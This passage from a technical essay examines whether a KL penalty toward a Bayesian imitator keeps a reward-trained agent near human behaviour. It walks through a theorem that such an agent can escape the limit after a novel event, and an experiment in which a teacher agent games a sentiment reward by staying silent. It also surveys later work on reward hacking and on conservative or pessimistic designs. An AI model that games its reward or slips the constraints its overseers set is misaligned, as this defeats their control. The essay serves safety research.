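This looks like Bayes' rule with the base policy as the prior. With λ = 0.05, if one response scores 0.5 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A response that the base policy almost never gives can therefore become common, provided its base probability is not zero.

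Other measures of distance can be worse. Cohen and colleagues show that if a designer limits total variation distance instead, the only actions that become more probable are those that maximize the expected reward, even if the base is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. This is a problem because designers add a limit on the grounds that maximizing the reward might be bad.

### Why a Bayesian imitator gives way

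In the theorem, the base policy is the Bayes mixture ξ under the universal prior, conditioned on a history of human actions. The agent maximizes a utility function U over a run with a fixed last step, and it also uses ξ to predict the consequences of its actions.

A Bayesian imitator doesn't know exactly what the demonstrator would do, so it gives some credence to actions the demonstrator would never take. An agent trained for reward can search the behaviour the imitator considers possible for whatever gets the most reward, and adopt that as its policy. With unlimited computation, a policy that nearly maximizes reward has a short description, consisting of a program for the utility function and an instruction to search for the best plan. An open-minded imitator favours short descriptions, so it is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour in a situation it has never seen.

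The proof makes this exact. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time. Take any program s in the imitator's class and write a variant s′, which runs s as long as E has not happened and afterwards computes a near-optimal policy for U. Each variant is longer than its original by a limited number of bits, so it starts with a fixed fraction of the original's weight. It keeps that fraction until E happens, just as "High until noon" did until noon. Once E has happened, every variant predicts that the demonstrator will behave as a near-optimal reward seeker. Together the variants hold at least the fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the imitator's posterior, where

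n = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d

Here u is the target value multiplied by the mixture's probability of the history, and d is a constant that depends on the programming language. The imitator therefore assigns any sequence of actions at least 2⁻ⁿ times the probability that the near-optimal policy assigns it. It follows that the KL divergence of that policy from the imitator, over the rest of the run, is at most n bits. The target can be arbitrarily close to the maximum, and choosing a rough target keeps K(u) small.

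*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses almost the same construction to opposite effect. Its variants predict ruin after E, which makes the agent careful. The variants here predict that a human would start maximizing reward, which leaves the agent free to do so. Neither proof requires the true hypothesis to be in the class.

The bound hardly depends on how long the run lasts. The description of U has to include the last step, but doubling the length of the run adds only about one bit. Suppose n is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, and a million tokens remain. The average divergence is then at most 0.0007 nats per token. If the agent had to diverge equally at every token, it could raise a 1% probability to about 1.4% each time, which few people would notice. But the bound limits only the divergence of the whole sequence, which is the sum of the expected divergences of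 its tokens, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states in a lemma. The agent can therefore use all 693 nats at the start.

The penalty does not recur because the base model's predictions depend on the transcript. Suppose the teacher in the earlier conversation stays silent twenty times in a row, and the base model comes to predict silence.

| Empty reply | Base model's probability | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
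| First | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Second | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Third | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Fourth | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Fifth to twentieth | 0.99 each | 0.16 in all |

The total is about 9.1 nats. If the base had kept the probability at 0.001 throughout, twenty silences would have added up to 138 nats. The total is lower because the imitator treats the agent's own past actions as evidence about the person it imitates. The conservative imitator of the previous section does not do this, since it updates only on what the demonstrator chose. But a language model conditions on everything in the transcript, including its own earlier output.

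A designer could respond by setting a total budget far below 693 nats. The theorem would then no longer show that the agent can switch completely, but the agent might still be able to, because n is only an upper limit on the nats required. Even a tight budget permits some risk. An agent that follows the near-optimal policy with probability p, and otherwise imitates, uses at most p times the nats of a complete switch, so a budget of 10 nats allows a 1.4% chance of full optimization. As with Golden Handcuffs, nobody has computed the constant for any actual programming language, so a designer cannot calculate a safe budget from the formula.

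The agent also doesn't need luck to reach an unprecedented situation. It can imitate faithfully, using none of its budget, until something new and simple happens, and then use the budget. Cohen and colleagues prove that such events never run out. For example, the clock reaching a new number is a new event, and there are always numbers ahead with very short descriptions, such as 10¹⁰⁰. The complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

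The failure would not occur if the base were the human demonstrator rather than a model of one. A person who would never start maximizing U after E gives that behaviour a probability of zero, so the divergence would be infinite. The failure depends entirely on the imitator's uncertainty, which collecting more data of the familiar kind doesn't remove.

### A teacher who stops talking

For the experiment, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mistral's open language model Mixtral, which was trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A small sentiment classifier scored each student response from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher received the score as reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Making a student sound happy plausibly goes with good teaching in ordinary conversations,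 but nobody would want a teacher to maximize it.

Cohen and colleagues trained one new layer rather than retraining the whole network. The layer had about 390 million weights, took Mixtral's last internal activations as input and adjusted its probabilities for the next token. They first tried the usual constant penalty per token, but it became too small to matter once the agent had found a strategy with a high enough reward. When they raised the penalty, the agent never started to learn. They therefore built the limit into the policy by giving the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for each episode. One of the agent's outputs determined how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token. During the first half of training, which lasted six million steps, the budget rose slowly from zero to its final value. They ran the larger budget three times and the smaller one four times, but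 excluded one of the four because the agent earned much less reward than in the other runs.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student soon fell silent too, and the classifier gave each empty response the neutral score of 0.5. An ordinary exchange might earn more than 0.5, but it uses far more of the episode's 256 tokens. If each ordinary exchange took 40 tokens and earned a perfect 1, an episode would yield about 6, whereas empty exchanges of 8 tokens each would yield 16. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more empty exchanges. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the agent to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it used most of that budget moving towards silence and partly succeeded.

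As the theorem suggests, most of the divergence from the base model came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added little. Cohen and colleagues also trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, although a smaller allowance per token might be expected to bring behaviour closer to the base model's. They conclude that developers should consider the total divergence over a run rather than the divergence per token.

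They then had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the first of each pair, with margins of error of about 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

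The experiment did not include an unprecedented event of the kind in the proof, so it does not show how the agent would have behaved after one. The closest equivalent is the agent's own first silences, which produce a kind of transcript that is rare in Mixtral's training data. After them, Mixtral readily predicts more silence.

### How closely the experiment matches the theorem

Cohen and colleagues describe their formal results as "plausibly relevant in practice" and say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. In their view, the experiment shows an agent amplifying a small credence and turning a predictor towards simple behaviour while incurring only a small penalty. It does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal. Silence is a simple pattern whatever the reward, and it happened to earn a high reward here. In the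 theorem, the simple thing is a program that searches for the best plan, and the imitator can do the enormous computation this takes without penalty. The dangerous part of the conclusion depends on the imitator giving such a program appreciable probability, but a network of fixed size may give a great deal of probability to repeated blank lines and almost none to a competent long-range planner.

The comparison with real human behaviour is also indirect. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats away from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the model of that behaviour. Their guess is reasonable, but they did not count such conversations. Text from the internet includes worksheets and forms with blank lines after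 a speaker's name, and Mixtral may have been right to expect more blanks after the first few. In that case, the agent would still have escaped the limit, but by exploiting a difference between the training text and good teaching rather than a Bayesian's open-mindedness.

The experiment used one model and one reward and had six usable runs, which is too little evidence to settle which explanation is right. Systems trained on reward exploit flawed scores in many settings, and explaining this doesn't require a universal prior. The divergence at the start of the episode and the failure of longer episodes to dilute the change are more relevant to the theorem, but any predictor that readily continues a repeated pattern would produce both. A sharper test would compare base models that differ in how many continuations they treat as plausible in unfamiliar situations, and check whether those that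 allow more are easier to exploit. Another would use a known program as the demonstrator, so that researchers could measure the divergence from the true policy instead of guessing it.

Despite these gaps, this case differs from the earlier idealized results because reasoning about an ideal Bayesian imitator led to a prediction that could have failed in a trained network. The guarantees for BoMAI, the pessimistic agents and the conservative imitator depend on posteriors or prior weights that nobody can read out of a network, so a network that behaved well would hardly confirm them. MONA could be tested, but its incentive argument doesn't rely on Bayesian inference. In this experiment, the network could have incurred the penalty again for every silence, or moved closer to the base model as episodes grew longer, but it did neither. This gives the warning some support from a network, although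 the catastrophic version remains a theorem about Solomonoff induction.

### Penalties in later training

Later results bear on the practical side of the warning, though none repeats the experiment with a fixed total budget. The closest is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which reports on a policy built from Llama-3.1-8B and trained on another language model's scores. The researchers tried training with no KL penalty and with penalty strengths of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every setting, as measured by a stronger judge that had played no part in the training. The researchers note that this agrees with Gao and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement on a more trusted reward. Cohen and colleagues offer their mechanism as part of the explanation for that earlier result.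 It could also help explain the new one, but penalties that were simply too weak would produce the same result.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) applies similar logic in a lemma about a model rewarded when its final answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the whole chain of reasoning incurs a penalty at every token, while changing only the answer incurs it at just a few. The model therefore gets the reward with the smallest penalty by making its answers agree and leaving the reasoning as it was. The agent concentrates its departure at the end of the response here and at the start of the episode in the teacher experiment. In both cases, a sum over tokens does not reflect how much a few of them matter.

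Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues write in their abstract that all current cutting-edge language models are trained for reward under KL regularization to a predictive base, but this was already too broad when the conference version appeared. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system for models that reason at length, omits the KL term on the grounds that such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists four other projects that omitted it and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and still reported substantial gains. In another project, Skywork-OR1, the penalty held the model so close to its starting point that its scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving, and the team dropped it.

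*CARE-RFT* (2026) attributes the restriction to the penalty growing without limit wherever the base model gives a token almost no probability, since new ways of reasoning may begin with such tokens. The same property makes the measure attractive for safety. The paper also finds that the penalty helps a model stay factual and keep its confidence in line with its accuracy. This finding is compatible with the theorem, because a penalty can block a single very improbable step and still allow a simple pattern that becomes probable once it has started.

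The warning still applies when the penalty is dropped, because the penalty was the only thing tying the agent to human behaviour, and training then depends entirely on the reward. DAPO's reward is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model cannot raise it merely by sounding convincing. Many tasks have no such check. Guerreiro (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing on a learned reward model. The models' scores kept rising while their results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. To address this, Guerreiro had a language model read samples during training and write penalties for the unwanted habits it found, which sustained longer training and gave better results. This method targets recognizable habits, whereas a limit on divergence was supposed to cover those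 that nobody had thought of.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the limit but replacing its base, the Bayes mixture, with a conservative imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability given by any of its leading models. They describe this as a change of principle, from forbidding what the demonstrator would certainly never do, according to the imitator, to forbidding what the demonstrator might never do.

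Suppose three leading models, with posterior weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, assign probabilities of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0 to a harmful action. The mixture assigns it about 0.002, so an agent could make the action certain with a KL divergence of 6.2 nats from the mixture. The conservative imitator assigns it 0, so an agent held to any finite KL limit from that imitator could not make the action certain.

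The proof assumes that the true demonstrator model μ is among the leading models. The conservative imitator ν then never gives an action a higher probability than μ does. Lower probabilities in the base mean a larger divergence, so KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ) for every policy π. Any policy that satisfies the KL limit relative to the imitator therefore also satisfies it relative to the human demonstrator.

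This is still a theorem about an idealized Bayesian agent. Like the conservative imitator's guarantees, it requires the true model to be in the class and to stay among the leading models. The guarantee is also limited by the demonstrator, since it rules out only what the demonstrator would never do. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent may still make a habit of something the demonstrator would do once in 485 million runs.

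Caution also limits what this agent can do. If the leading models disagree too much, no policy satisfies the limit, so the agent must be free to refuse to act and, ideally, to ask a human. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" from such a system, but not the most that superhuman intelligence could achieve. In the comments on a LessWrong post about their paper, one person argues that people can judge results further from their experience than they can judge methods. For example, a person might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if some of the steps towards it made no sense as things that person might do. Another commenter replies that extrapolating reward to new situations is also unreliable, and that imitation isn't obviously more limited than reward.

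The third comparison in the same discussion is with adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In both cases an optimizer searches for a large effect within a small permitted distance. One defence for images checks them at several scales, and the commenter wonders whether a penalty could examine a summary of the text as well as its tokens. A teacher who says nothing for a whole lesson would stand out in a summary. The commenter says a penalty relative to the true human policy would catch this automatically, if anyone could compute it.

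No one has trained a language model with the conservative imitator as its base. Cohen and colleagues say that how to approximate that imitator efficiently enough for practical use is an open question, and they hope for a major effort by industry. A set of separately trained networks might stand in for the leading models, but they are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the set covers all the relevant possibilities.

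*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a way to put pessimism into the reward instead, by fine-tuning the reward model to stop overrating unfamiliar responses. Without a KL penalty, policies trained on the original reward model drifted far from the base and performed badly, while those trained on the pessimistic version performed well. This is encouraging evidence that a network can learn some useful caution. But it concerns responses that today's evaluators can judge, and it doesn't guarantee that a policy will avoid actions the demonstrator would never take.

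*Safety cases for Pessimism* develops the earlier idea of an adversary that looks for bad but plausible world-models. The agent trains inside the adversary's learned world-model, where it can try a new kind of lie or tampering and be punished as a pessimist would expect. To keep the agent from becoming too cautious to act, the essay suggests restricting the pessimism to a few questions, such as whether the agent is lying. The proposal is untested.

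## Experiments on whether gradient training approximates Bayesian inference

If ordinary training already approximates Bayesian inference, developers might inherit some of the theory without building a posterior by hand. Ebtekar and Cohen describe AIXI as an idealization of the simplicity bias of large neural networks, meaning their tendency to settle on simple explanations of the data. They cite three papers in support, all of which concern how networks generalize to new data of a familiar kind. People who call networks approximately Bayesian may mean any of three things:

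- Over many training runs, gradient descent arrives at each function about as often as Bayesian sampling of random networks would.
- A single trained network, reading a series of observations in its input, changes its predictions as Bayes' rule requires.
- Training for reward preserves these properties, or is itself a kind of Bayesian inference.

A network could be a typical sample from a posterior and still update badly on what it reads. The safe designs use a posterior when they choose an action, so they depend most on how a single network updates, but the most thorough experiments study training runs.

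### Drawing networks at random

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses the name "Guess and Check" for repeatedly picking all of a network's weights at random until the network labels every training example correctly. The resulting network is a sample from a Bayesian posterior over functions. Each function's prior probability is the share of random weight settings that compute it, and the data rule out every function that mislabels an example. The procedure becomes impractically slow with more than a few dozen examples, so any claim about larger networks needs an indirect comparison.

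*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) relates gradient training to posterior sampling through a process called Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every step. After a very long run, the probability of finding the weights at a setting ω is proportional to

e^(−C(ω)/T)

where C is the total loss, including any penalty on large weights, and T is a temperature that depends on the amount of noise. With T = 1 this is the Bayesian posterior. The chance of ending in a particular valley of the loss is then proportional to the posterior probability of the whole valley, so a broad valley attracts more runs than a narrow one of the same depth. Ordinary training differs from this process because its noise comes from the random choice of examples, and it stops after a limited time.

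These differences can be large. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) solves a simplified model exactly and finds that the weights end up on a one-dimensional line, whereas the Bayesian posterior is spread over the whole space. The KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite in both directions. But many weight settings compute the same function, so two distributions over weights that barely overlap can still produce the same functions equally often. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis made an early comparison of how often two variants of gradient descent and Bayesian inference produce each function. The probabilities were similar, with some signs of divergence.

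### A million trained networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary kind, which uses random batches of examples. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to sort images of handwritten digits into odd and even. Training used 10,000 images and stopped when the network labelled all of them correctly. Mingard and colleagues then recorded the network's labels for 100 test images, and treated two networks as computing the same function if all 100 labels matched. This allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different functions.

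"Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost" compares a million networks trained from different random starting weights with a million samples from a Gaussian process, which approximates the Bayesian posterior of a very wide network. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both sets. Their frequencies in the two sets typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although the average probability of a function is only 10⁻³⁰. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Bayesian samples 1.61%. The correlation between the two sets of frequencies was similar for other optimizers and for other networks trained on pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data.

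This is strong evidence that most of a network's bias toward some functions over others exists before training, in the way weights map to functions. But the match with Bayesian inference is only approximate, and the remaining differences matter for safety.

| Functions | Share of trained networks | Share of Bayesian samples |
|---|---|---|
| The 913 that appeared on both sides | 97.70% | 99.96% |
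| Those that appeared on one side only | 2.30% | 0.04% |

If the two samples came from one distribution, the shares in the last row would be about equal. About 23,000 of the million trained networks computed a function outside the shared set, more than 50 times the rate among Bayesian samples. This discrepancy is small for most purposes, but a safety guarantee needs a bound on the ratio of probabilities for rare behaviour, and here the ratio is furthest from 1 among the rarer functions.

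Methods with similar average errors can still produce different functions. The neural tangent kernel describes mathematically how gradient descent trains infinitely wide networks in infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, close to the other two. Yet about a third of the SGD-trained networks learned functions that never appeared in ten million samples from the kernel.

A million runs also cannot measure probabilities much below one in a million. Mingard and colleagues could calculate Bayesian probabilities for functions that make many errors, but could only conjecture that gradient descent treats those functions the same way. More importantly, they define a function by its labels on just 100 images from the same collection as the training data. The experiment would therefore count two networks with the same 100 labels as identical even if they behaved quite differently on a photograph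 of a face.

### The prior inside the architecture

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2025) studies which functions random networks tend to compute, using a system small enough to analyse in detail. The inputs are the 128 strings of seven bits, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each. This gives 2¹²⁸ functions, each of which can be written as a string of 128 bits. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the paper estimates the complexity of each string with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which detects repeated patterns.

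Across 10⁸ random settings of the weights for a ten-layer network, a function's prior probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its estimated complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the prior fell only slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 100 would together have 32 times the probability of those of complexity 50, and the network would tend to overfit.

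Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution. With a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the increase in the number of functions with complexity. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, these networks generalized much worse on simple targets than networks with the narrower distribution. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions fitting the data did no better than chance.

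They then predicted the outcome of training from Bayes' rule. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With 64 examples, a function that errs on 10% of inputs fits them all about once in 850 cases, and one that errs on 2% does so 27% of the time. Multiplying such probabilities by the prior for each level of complexity gave a prediction that closely matched the results of gradient descent over 1,000 starting points and training sets. The prediction used no information about gradient descent, so its accuracy supports the Bayesian account in this system.

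The measured prior resembles the universal prior in that both roughly halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of complexity. But the measured prior depends on the network's design and starting weights, which a developer chooses. Changing the universal machine also changes the universal prior, but only within a constant factor that holds for every hypothesis. The universal prior also covers every computable hypothesis, including programs that run for an extremely long time, whereas the experiment covered labels for 128 inputs.

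The direction of the inequality matters as well. The general bound that Mingard and colleagues use has the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

with a and b constants. It puts a ceiling on the probability of complex functions. The proof for Golden Handcuffs needs a floor, a minimum weight for every simple hypothesis, including the one in which a new event ruins everything. A ceiling that falls with complexity is compatible with giving some simple functions almost no weight.

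A function that a short program can compute need not be simple for a neural network. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string is odd, is a plausible example. Mingard and colleagues measure complexity for images by the share of inputs that lie close to an input with a different label. By a similar measure, parity has the maximum possible complexity, because changing any single bit changes the answer.

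The 2025 paper calls the link to Solomonoff induction an interesting direction to explore. Mingard, Rees and colleagues wrote in an earlier version, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), that much more work was needed to determine whether such connections were "superficial or profound". They also accept that gradient descent adds useful preferences of its own, and think these probably explain much of the recent progress in large language models. There is good evidence that networks favour simple functions, but the researchers who collected it claim less than would be needed to apply a theorem about AIXI to neural networks.

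### A floor for functions that narrow networks compute

Buzaglo and colleagues prove a lower bound on the prior weight p for a limited class of functions. They assume that a narrow "teacher" network would label all the data correctly, and ask how probable it is that a much wider random network computes the same function. The wide network can copy the teacher with a few of its units and switch off the rest. In one version of the architecture, every unit has a scaling factor, and setting that factor to zero switches off the unit whatever its other weights are. A great many weight settings therefore compute the teacher's function, and each adds to p.

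If the data are independent draws from one source, a network sampled by Guess and Check has an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given more than

( ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / ε

training examples. The main term, ln(1/p), has the same form as the bound ln(1/w(μ)) on the total error of a Bayesian predictor. In both cases, the amount of data needed depends on the prior weight of the truth.

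For example, with 20 inputs, a wide network with 1,000 hidden units, a teacher with 10, and weights that can each take four values, the theorem gives p ≥ e^(−3066), or about 10⁻¹³³². With ε and δ both at 0.05, about 62,000 examples are enough. A bound based on counting all the wide network's weights would require about 640,000. p is far too small for anyone to find such a network by guessing, but the amount of data the sampler needs depends on the logarithm of p, which is modest.

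The theorem describes networks sampled at random, so applying it to gradient descent requires evidence like that from the million trained networks. The theorem also assumes that some teacher network labels the data without error. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would match the accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, if a teacher with about 241,000 weights could label ResNet18's data. The error rate in that calculation is 30%, and they cannot confirm that such a teacher exists. They outline an extension to teachers that make some errors, but the amount of data needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

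This floor could in principle apply to the hypotheses that make a pessimistic agent cautious. In the most favourable case, a teacher might need only one extra hidden unit to change its answer after a new event, and the unit would have no effect on familiar inputs. In the example, this unit adds 20 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, which lowers the guaranteed prior weight by a factor of 4²¹, or about four trillion. If the true prior weights followed these bounds, a developer would expect to draw trillions of networks that fit the data before finding one with the unit, so a single sampled network would almost certainly lack it. That network may be a good sample from the posterior, but it does not represent the posterior's uncertainty.

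The remaining paper that Ebtekar and Cohen cite, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi and colleagues, 2024), proves bounds on the average loss of language models trained to be highly compressible. This supports a connection between compression and generalization in much larger networks. Like the theorem about narrow teachers, the bounds concern average performance on data from the training source, so they do not bound errors after an event that this source never produced.

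### Updating on what the network reads

A language model can adapt to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. One reason to expect this to look Bayesian is that Bayesian predictions can minimize the training loss. Suppose a developer trains a network on sequences from many sources, choosing a source ν with probability w(ν) for each sequence, and the network isn't told which source was chosen. After a history x, the loss is lowest, on average, if the network predicts the true frequency of the next symbol among all sequences that begin with x. This is the forecast of the Bayes mixture ξ from the first section, with w(ν) as the prior. If the sources are the machines in that section's example, in the same proportions, the forecast is 0.70 after three 1s.

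The prior in this argument is the mix of sources in the training data, whereas in the experiments on digits and seven-bit strings it came from the architecture. Both affect a real network, because the architecture and the optimizer determine how close training comes to the best prediction and how the network handles sequences unlike any in the data.

Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, took this argument to its limit by training networks on the output of randomly generated computer programs. If the generator weights programs according to the universal prior, the best possible predictor for the data is Solomonoff's, apart from the limits on running time that any real generator must impose. They found that training on such data can teach networks prediction strategies that are useful across many kinds of sequence. This work is the closest existing attempt to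 deliberately train a network to approximate the universal prior.

Even with this training data, the network gets almost no information about hypotheses with small weights. If it trains on 10¹² sequences, a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻⁶⁰ has a chance of about one in a million of producing any of them. A predictor that ignores a hypothesis of weight w increases its average loss by at most w times the KL divergence between that hypothesis and its own predictions. For a weight of 2⁻⁶⁰ and a divergence of 1,000 nats over a whole sequence, the increase is less than 10⁻¹⁵ nats, which is far too small to detect during training. Golden Handcuffs relies on hypotheses of about this weight or less. How a trained network handles them depends on how it generalizes, since nothing in its training data or loss would have corrected it.

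A network is also limited by computation, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more, but still only a finite amount. The universal prior does not depend on running time, so a short program that needs 10³⁰ steps to produce its next symbol still has a large weight. A network that cannot compute the program's prediction cannot include it in its average, however much data it is given.

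Language models train on human text, where nobody knows the sources or their weights, so researchers cannot compare the models' predictions with an exact mixture of those sources. They can instead test for properties that every Bayesian predictor must have. One is the martingale property, which applies to "exchangeable" data, where the order of the observations carries no information. On such data, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after one more observation.

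In the machine example, the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.70. Another 1 would raise it to 0.73, and a 0 would lower it to 0.62. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.62, or about 0.70, which matches the current forecast. A predictor fails the test if its forecasts drift on average as it extends a sequence with its own samples, because its current forecast should already account for any predictable drift.

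Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied checks of this kind to language models. They found violations in three experiments, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

This conclusion is right for a Bayesian who treats the observations as exchangeable, but a language model may have no reason to do so, because order matters in most text. If a predictor gives some weight to "High until noon", its expected forecast falls at noon, so it can fail the same test while following Bayes' rule exactly. Every next-token predictor is also trivially Bayesian, since it defines a probability for every sequence and is the exact mixture for a class that contains only itself. Calling a network Bayesian is therefore informative only if one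 specifies the class and the prior.

Passing the martingale test would show little about safety. A predictor that always forecasts 0.5 satisfies the martingale property but never learns. The property holds for every prior over exchangeable sequences, so passing the test does not show whether the prior includes the true hypothesis, which the competence results require, or the hypotheses predicting ruin that make an agent careful.

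### Reward training as inference

The predictors in current agents have also been trained for reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this training keeps a Bayesian form as long as it includes a KL penalty. They interpret the previous section's formula for the best policy as Bayes' rule, with exp(r/λ) as the evidence and the best policy as the posterior. They show that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing the policy's KL divergence from this posterior. This is variational inference, a standard method of searching a limited family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior that cannot be computed.

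Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and point out that it happens even with a perfectly accurate reward and a perfect search. They also note that methods which minimize a divergence without maximizing any reward work about as well, and conclude that minimizing the divergence is what keeps a model fluent and varied. The Bayesian view also separates choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach it.

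Here, "posterior" means a distribution over texts the model might write, whereas in the safety theorems it means a distribution over hypotheses about the world. The "evidence" is that the text deserves a high reward, and a text can deserve a high reward without being true. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 0.70 and answer B 0.30, and that A is correct in 70% of such cases. Suppose also that the reward model always scores A higher by 0.1 because A sounds more familiar.

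| Training | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Penalty λ = 0.05 | 0.945 | 0.055 |
| Penalty λ = 0.025 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| No penalty | 1 | 0 |

Both penalized rows are exact posteriors in Korbak and colleagues' sense, but A is still correct only 70% of the time. Halving λ has the same effect as counting the same evidence twice, which a Bayesian forecaster must never do. Reward training would preserve correct probabilities only if the reward divided by λ equalled the log-likelihood of real evidence. A reward that scores honest forecasts could be designed to favour correct probabilities, but ratings of how good an answer sounds are not guaranteed to favour them.

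Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary. It does not explain, for example, why expected reward in one set of experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. It also gives little guidance on how to choose training settings.

### Calibration before and after reward training

A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A Bayesian whose prior matches how the problems arise is calibrated on average, so calibration is one observable consequence of good Bayesian prediction.

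Korbak and colleagues cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) for the finding that larger language models are well calibrated. That study also found that a model trained on human preferences looked overconfident, but that rescaling its probabilities with a single temperature largely corrected this on the questions tested. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 after further training.

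These results fit the example of answers A and B. Reward training can distort probabilities without destroying the information behind them, and a KL penalty can limit the distortion, as in the *CARE-RFT* experiments. The results are evidence against the claim that reward training automatically preserves Bayesian prediction. Developers can measure the distortion and may be able to correct it, at least where they have questions with known answers.

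Calibration is a much weaker property than Bayesian inference, though. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is calibrated. Errors can also cancel across cases. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of harm to each of 1,000 actions, and 100 of them prove harmful. The model is calibrated on this set even if all 100 were of one unfamiliar type, for which the right probability was 100%. An agent that used the 10% figure to decide whether to call its mentor would treat these 100 actions like the other 900.

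### From a good approximation to the theorem

A theorem about exact Bayesian inference may not hold for a network that closely approximates it on typical inputs. Small errors can add up over many steps, as the first section showed, but the theorem can fail to hold for the network even if the error on typical inputs is exactly zero.

Let ξ be the ideal mixture used by Golden Handcuffs, and let E be a simple event that never occurs in the training data. Let q be a predictor that equals ξ until E happens, and afterwards predicts that rewards will stay between 0 and 1, as they always have. On every training example, and on every test from the same source, the two predictors have the same loss, are equally calibrated, and update identically.

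An agent that plans with ξ expects a value of −1 or lower after E, so its optimizing policy avoids causing E. An agent that plans with q may expect a value of 0.9 and cause E. The theorem holds for the first agent but not the second, and a tester cannot determine which predictor the network has learned by using data without E, however much there is.

Simplicity bias does not favour ξ over q, and may favour q. The bias applies to the function the network computes, which here is the whole rule for turning histories into predictions, and a rule that tracks a vast set of ways the world might depart from past patterns takes a lot of computation. Gradient descent could therefore approximate Bayesian sampling over functions very well and, because of this, settle on a predictor that is not Bayesian about new events.

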